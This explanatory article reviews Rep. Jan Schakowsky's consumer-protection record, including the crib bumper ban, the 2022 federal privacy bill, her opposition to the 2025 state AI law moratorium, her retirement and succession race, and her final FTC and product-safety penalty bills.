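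Supporters of the ban on crib bumpers usually cited 107 deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Enactment of the Safe Sleep For Babies Act* (2022) calls bumpers "responsible for" at least that many, which is probably too strong, because a bumper can be involved in a reported death without having caused it. But the study also found that the CPSC appeared to be substantially undercounting bumper deaths. Even the lower figures are a lot of deaths for a product that mostly prevents bumps and trapped limbs. Bumpers originally kept babies from falling through widely spaced slats, but a 1973 standard fixed that problem.

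In *Opposition to House Bill 3379 Regarding Crib Bumper Pads* (2021), a letter against a proposed ban in Oregon, the Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association argued for a federal standard that limited thickness and set performance tests. CPSC staff had acknowledged that bumpers probably prevented some injuries, and that parents without them might put other soft bedding in the crib. The second point is more serious, because loose bedding is dangerous too. The association also praised the 2008 law's process for setting nursery standards, the part of that law closest to Schakowsky's own bill.

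The letter also warned that exempting mesh products could create a monopoly. The federal act exempts unpadded mesh liners. As evidence that they are safer, the committee's 2019 report cites only a letter from the chief executive of BreathableBaby, which sells them. The exemption may still be right, since air passes through mesh, but Congress should have had better evidence for it.

Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, spoke for the bill in the House, which passed it on 23 June 2021. Its champions in the Senate included Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat. The Senate passed it on 3 May 2022, and it became law on 16 May. The bans took effect that November and covered old stock as well as new.

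The act probably made more difference for bumpers than for inclined sleepers. The CPSC had already approved a rule in June 2021 that would effectively prohibit inclined sleepers, though not immediately, but it had only proposed a standard for bumpers.

### The 2022 privacy bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was a more ambitious bill, and it did not become law. Pallone introduced it on 21 June 2022. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) lists Schakowsky, Bilirakis and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the senior Republican on Energy and Commerce, as its original cosponsors. Pallone, Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi had released a draft of the bill earlier that month, according to Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). Schakowsky's subcommittee approved the bill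 by voice vote two days after Pallone introduced it.

The bill would have limited companies to the personal data they reasonably needed to provide a service the customer had asked for, or for one of seventeen other permitted purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) sets out the other main duties:

- **Consent:** Companies would generally need a person's express consent before passing sensitive data to anyone else.
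- **Control:** People could see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising.
- **Children:** Companies could not target advertising at people they knew to be under 17.
- **Discrimination:** Most companies could not use data to discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics. The largest would also have to assess their algorithms for potential harms and send the results to the FTC.

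A weather app, for instance, could use your location to give you a forecast, but it would generally need your permission to sell that location to a data broker. The FTC and the states would enforce these duties, and after two years individuals could sue over many of them.

The tradeoff was that the bill would have preempted state laws "covered by the provisions" of the act, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It exempted sixteen categories of state law, such as general consumer protection and data-breach notification, and a few laws by name, including the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers data such as fingerprints. The Illinois exemption made preemption easier for an Illinois member than for a Californian to accept.

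Schakowsky accepted the bill but told the committee on 20 July 2022 that it was "not the bill that I would write in a perfect world" (Schakowsky, 2022, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). The only change she named concerned arbitration. Companies often write contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator, and the bill would have voided such clauses only for minors and for claims involving physical harm or gender-based or partner violence. Most adults with such a clause could still have been barred from taking a dispute to court.

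Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to make the bill a minimum standard that any state could exceed. She argued that Congress was too slow to keep up with technology. Pallone replied that no state had a law as strong as the bill and that her amendment would wreck the compromise. The committee rejected the amendment 48 to 8, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, a report from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The committee then approved the bill 53 to 2. Schakowsky voted for it, and only Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, another Californian, voted against it.

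Schakowsky hoped for a House vote the following week, but none was held. Nancy Pelosi, her longtime ally, represented San Francisco and, as Speaker, decided what reached the floor. That September Pelosi sided with California's governor and privacy agency and said the state had to be able to keep its stronger protections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). The bill was also in trouble in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in it, so it might not have become law even with Pelosi's support.

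Schakowsky had already seen privacy legislation fail while Democrats controlled the House. After Republicans took over in January 2023, the committee worked on another bipartisan privacy bill, but House Republican leaders stopped it under pressure from large technology companies, according to Pallone.

### The state AI law moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. They put the proposal in a large budget bill, which the Senate could pass without the 60 votes that most bills need. The moratorium covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement*. Schakowsky called it a "giant gift to Big Tech" the day before the committee took it up, but the committee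 approved it.

The consumer subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, its first since she had announced her retirement. Supporters of the moratorium had two main arguments, which appear in the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026):

- **Conflicting rules:** John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that lawmakers across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. A large company could afford to follow 50 sets of rules, but a startup might not.
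- **Competition with China:** Bilirakis, by then the subcommittee's chair, said that China was close behind and that heavy regulation could cost the United States its lead. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, put Chinese models at 85 to 90 percent of the level of the best American ones.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that limited taxes on the internet. He said existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection would still apply to AI. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, had also endorsed a moratorium, after signing a broad AI law that he came to think was too complex.

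Schakowsky opposed the moratorium on consumer protection grounds. In her written statement, *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky* (Schakowsky 2025), she called it "a big handout to Big Tech." She wrote that state laws protect privacy and help stop scams, and that Congress should pass comprehensive federal legislation. In her spoken remarks, she called the plan "reckless" and said the pause should last "zero time." She then asked Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, which dangers most needed regulation. Kak named scams and manipulative AI companions, opaque systems that affect housing and health care, and secret algorithms that raise prices or lower wages.

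This was a reasonable case for regulating AI, but it did not really answer the other side. Schakowsky said nothing about China or about how a small company should cope with dozens of different laws. She also overstated the danger of scams, since states could still have prosecuted AI fraud under general fraud laws. But they would have lost rules aimed at AI itself, such as requirements to disclose its use, which can prevent harm that a victim would otherwise have to discover and take to court.

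Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who used the rest of Schakowsky's time, had a better reply. She agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but said the moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act. Under the 2022 privacy bill, companies would have had to accept new federal duties to get rid of conflicting state laws. The moratorium would have given them most of that benefit in AI without new duties, leaving them little reason to agree to a federal law later.

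The House passed the budget bill the next day with the moratorium in it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it. Schakowsky had objected, but she was in the minority and could not have stopped the moratorium in the House.

Her record shows that she did not object to preemption as such. In 2022 she supported a bill that overrode five states' comprehensive privacy laws, because it gave people new federal rights in return. The moratorium offered nothing in return, and she complained in a written statement that it "only takes away their rights." Party loyalty may have played some part, since only the 2022 bill was bipartisan, but the difference between the two proposals was enough to explain her position on its own.

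In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft AI bill. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objected that the draft would set a limit on state laws rather than a minimum that states could exceed, much as California's defenders had argued in 2022. Schakowsky was not among the six members who released the draft. Her support for the privacy bill does not show whether she would accept this trade, since that depends on how the new federal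 duties compare with the state laws they would replace.

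## The decision to retire and the final term

Schakowsky announced on 5 May 2025 that she would not seek a fifteenth term. She was speaking at her Ultimate Women's Power Lunch, an annual fundraiser then in its 24th year, at the Sheraton Grand hotel in Chicago. The guests included Governor Pritzker, whom she had beaten in the 1998 primary. Reports of her retirement were already circulating, but she said she had decided only in the previous few days, according to CBS News' *Illinois Rep. Jan Schakowsky retiring at end of term*.

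Schakowsky said little about her reasons for retiring. She told Schulte (2025), in *US Rep. Jan Schakowsky, who represents North Side, north, NW suburbs*, that "the time has come to let others take care of their place" and that the decision had been easier than she expected. Her written statement said that she had always tried to guide younger leaders and that it was time to "pass the baton." She also looked forward to more time with her family.

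Schakowsky was proudest of helping to pass the Affordable Care Act. Her statement also listed consumer laws that protected children from dangerous products, improvements in auto safety, and her work to oppose privatizing Social Security and make prescription drugs cheaper. She wrote that the most rewarding part of the job was dealing directly with constituents, including fellow shoppers "at my local Jewel," the grocery chain that had started printing dates on its food in 1970.

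Schakowsky's final term ends in January 2027, because House terms last two years and she was last elected in November 2024. Some biographies incorrectly say that it ends in January 2026.

### The months before the announcement

Schakowsky was 80 and would turn 81 later that month. Senator Dick Durbin, also 80, had announced less than two weeks earlier that he would not run again in 2026. Schakowsky also had a well-funded primary opponent for the first time in years. Kat Abughazaleh, a 26-year-old former journalist with a large online following, had entered the race in March, a week before the fundraising quarter ended. Abughazaleh raised $379,000 in that week, while Schakowsky raised about $213,000 in the whole quarter, according to Newsday.

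Roll Call's *Progressive stalwart Rep. Jan Schakowsky announces retirement* says these figures set off speculation that she would retire. They did not show that she was losing. She had $877,000 in the bank, more than twice as much as Abughazaleh, who had moved to the Chicago area only the previous summer and did not yet live in the district. Schakowsky had won more than 68 percent of the vote the previous November. Her last primary challenger, a write-in candidate in 2020, had received less than 1 percent.

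Her age, Durbin's retirement or the challenge might have influenced her decision to leave, but she did not cite any of them as a reason.

### Her colleagues' praise and the argument over Gaza

Pritzker called her "a fearless trailblazer" that day, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called her a "principled, progressive leader." Even Abughazaleh thanked her for "decades of exceptional public service."

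In his tribute, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, recalled meeting her when she was knocking on doors for his 2008 special election. Mike Quigley, another Illinois Democrat, pointed out that all twenty of the state's House members were men when she was first elected, and counted the change since then as part of her legacy. She could not have brought about that change alone, but she had spent years raising money for women candidates, so it was reasonable to give her some of the credit.

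Her record on Israel and Gaza was more open to criticism from the left. Daily Herald's *‘Time for me to pass the baton’* describes her as Jewish and a supporter of Israel as a Jewish state, but also as one of the members who urged President Biden to reconsider arms shipments during the war in Gaza. She boycotted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speeches to Congress in 2015 and 2024 and called him "neither pro-democracy nor pro-peace."

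Whether this was enough depends mostly on whether one thinks military aid to Israel should have continued at all. For someone who wanted the United States to stop arming Israel, it was not enough, because asking Biden to reconsider the shipments left the decision with him, and boycotting a speech did not affect the supply of weapons. In her defense, Schakowsky had publicly opposed an Israeli prime minister nine years before the 2024 speech, and she pressed a president of her own party while she held a leadership post.

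The contest to replace her involved the same disagreement. IfNotNow Chicago, a Jewish group that opposes American support for Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, endorsed Abughazaleh, as did Justice Democrats, which backs left-wing challengers. Schakowsky was not a candidate by the time the groups made these endorsements.

### The race to succeed her

Schakowsky declined to name a preferred successor on the day she announced her retirement. She later endorsed Daniel Biss, the mayor of Evanston and a former state legislator, whom many had long seen as a possible candidate to succeed her. Biss had lost the 2018 Democratic primary for governor to Pritzker.

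More than a dozen Democrats ran in the primary on 17 March 2026. By late February they had raised almost $14 million and spent almost $11 million, according to Shaw Local (2026). The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the largest pro-Israel lobbying group, and associated groups spent millions more to promote state senator Laura Fine and oppose Biss and Abughazaleh.

Biss won with 29.6 percent of the vote. Abughazaleh received 25.6 percent and Fine 20.4 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daniel Bliss [sic] defeats Kat Abughazaleh in Democratic primary to replace Jan Schakowsky*. The Intercept's *Illinois Results* (2026) called the result a blow to both the left and AIPAC.

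Schakowsky's endorsement may have mattered in a race decided by four percentage points, but Biss also had the support of Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. Michigan Public's *Daniel Biss wins Democratic primary for closely-watched Illinois House seat* (2026) reports that he had been seen as the frontrunner. Biss's share of the vote was well below the 45.1 percent Schakowsky won in 1998, mainly because many more candidates split it. Abughazaleh's result does not show how she would have done against Schakowsky, since many of the other candidates would probably not have run against the incumbent.

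The general election was much less uncertain because Kamala Harris had carried the district by more than 36 points in 2024. On 3 November 2026, Biss defeated the Republican, John Elleson, a pastor from Arlington Heights. In January, Biss will become the district's first new representative in 28 years.

### The last bills

Schakowsky remained the ranking member of the consumer subcommittee after the fight over the state AI law moratorium. In her last months in office, she introduced a series of consumer bills, most of them new versions of older ones.

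Several of Schakowsky's final-term bills concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In July 2026 she, Yvette Clarke of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey reintroduced a bill to restore the agency's power to recover money for defrauded consumers, which the Supreme Court had limited in 2021. On 1 October she and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, announced two bills, described in her office's *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026).

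Schakowsky's bill, the FTC Autonomy Act, would let the agency's own lawyers seek civil penalties in court without first going to the Justice Department, as they must now. When she introduced an earlier version, her office's *Schakowsky Reintroduces the FTC Autonomy Act* (2023) said that this requirement "serves no purpose." That is a little too strong, because a second agency's review can catch a weak case before a company has to defend itself. But the review also takes time, and the FTC's lawyers already know the case. The bill's title suggests broader independence than this change would give the agency.

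Castor's bill, the 21st Century FTC Act, would change more. It would let the FTC write rules on unfair or deceptive practices through the procedure most federal agencies use, which is faster than the one it must follow now. It would also allow fines for a first violation of the FTC Act. Today, if a company deceives its customers in a way that no rule or order covers, the FTC can generally order it to stop but cannot fine it.

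The objection to first-time fines is that "unfair or deceptive" is a broad standard, so a company might not know in advance that it was breaking the law. Faster rulemaking would partly address this, since the FTC could specify sooner what it considers illegal. The current system is also unfair, because a company that invents a new way to mislead people risks little the first time.

On 9 October Schakowsky introduced her second proposal of the month, the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026, with Lori Trahan and Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. It would protect current and former employees from retaliation if they told the FTC about violations of consumer protection or antitrust law, and offer them incentives to come forward. The FTC has no comprehensive program of this kind, according to her office's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).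 The sponsors timed the announcement to the release of *The Social Reckoning*, a film about Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed what she had learned there about the company's effects on children.

Under the 2021 version, a whistleblower could have received 10 to 30 percent of the money the FTC collected, according to Constantine Cannon's *What Potential Whistleblowers Need to Know About the Proposed FTC Whistleblower Act*. In a case that brought in $50 million, that would be $5 million to $15 million. Awards this large may be reasonable because someone who reports an employer can lose a career over it, and protection from being fired does not help much with finding the next job.

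### Larger penalties for unsafe products

On 20 November Schakowsky and Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act, which would raise the CPSC's penalties. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had introduced the Senate companion in August with four other Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would make these changes to the limits in CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021):

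| | Limits in effect since January 2022 | CAP Act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum for each violation | $120,000 | $250,000 |
| Maximum for a related series of violations | $17.15 million | No limit |
| Adjustment for inflation | Every five years | Every year |

The 2008 product safety law set the limits at $100,000 and $15 million, before adjustment for inflation. The next five-year adjustment was due on 1 December 2026, so both limits should rise somewhat in 2027 even if Congress does nothing.

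Removing the limit on penalties for a series of violations matters far more than raising the penalty for each one. The law generally treats each product as a separate violation, so a company reaches the $17.15 million limit after 143 products. In 2023 the shopping channel HSN agreed to pay $16 million, or about $3 a steamer, for failing to promptly report a defect in about 5.4 million clothes steamers. *Strong Enforcement Tools Are Needed to Protect Americans from Unsafe Products* (Griffin, 2026), a statement from the Consumer Federation of America, says HSN had received 91 reports of injury by then.

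Recent settlements also suggest that the limit is holding penalties down. In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to promptly report a treadmill defect that had injured more than 70 people, according to *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Peter Welch's office. That is 98 percent of the maximum. Schakowsky argued that the current limits let large companies avoid real accountability, and she was probably right about companies with billions in revenue. Peter Feldman, the Republican who became the CPSC's acting chairman, had raised a similar concern about large online retailers in 2021.

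The bill does go very far in the other direction. At $250,000 a steamer, HSN's theoretical maximum penalty would have been $1.35 trillion. The CPSC would never seek that much, since it has to consider factors such as the effect on a small business, but only the agency's judgment and the courts would limit the penalty in practice. A limit tied to a company's revenue would address the same problem and give companies a clearer idea of what they risked.

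Larger penalties also work only if the CPSC imposes them. Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a petition based on the magazine's investigation, says that the agency has lost staff and has stalled or withdrawn important safety rules. The 2026 settlements show that it is still pursuing some large cases, but most of those penalties punish companies for reporting a hazard late. A safety standard can keep the hazard out of the product, but the CAP Act would not restart the stalled rules.

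### What happens to the bills in January

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not enact before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. To revive them, lawmakers will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and restart the committee process.

Earlier versions of all these bills also stalled. LegiScan's *FTC Autonomy Act* (2021) lists as dead an earlier version that never got past a subcommittee, and Castor's bill also died in subcommittee in the following Congress. Schakowsky had introduced the CAP Act in January 2024 with Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, and the same five senators had sponsored it in the Senate, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Lawmakers Prioritize Consumer Safety and Introduce CAP Act* (2024).

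A bill introduced this late has almost no chance of passing, but it can serve as a draft for the next Congress. Schakowsky had done this before with the whistleblower bill. She and Trahan reintroduced it in November 2024, with less than two months left in that Congress, and her office already planned to bring it back, according to WNN's *FTC Whistleblower Award Program Bill Introduced With Plans for Reintroduction Next Session*. That version added a mandatory minimum award, so the sponsors were also using the repeated introductions to improve the text.

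This time someone other than Schakowsky will have to reintroduce the House bills. Welch is the obvious Senate sponsor for the CAP Act, since his term runs until January 2029. The FTC Autonomy Act will need a new lead sponsor.
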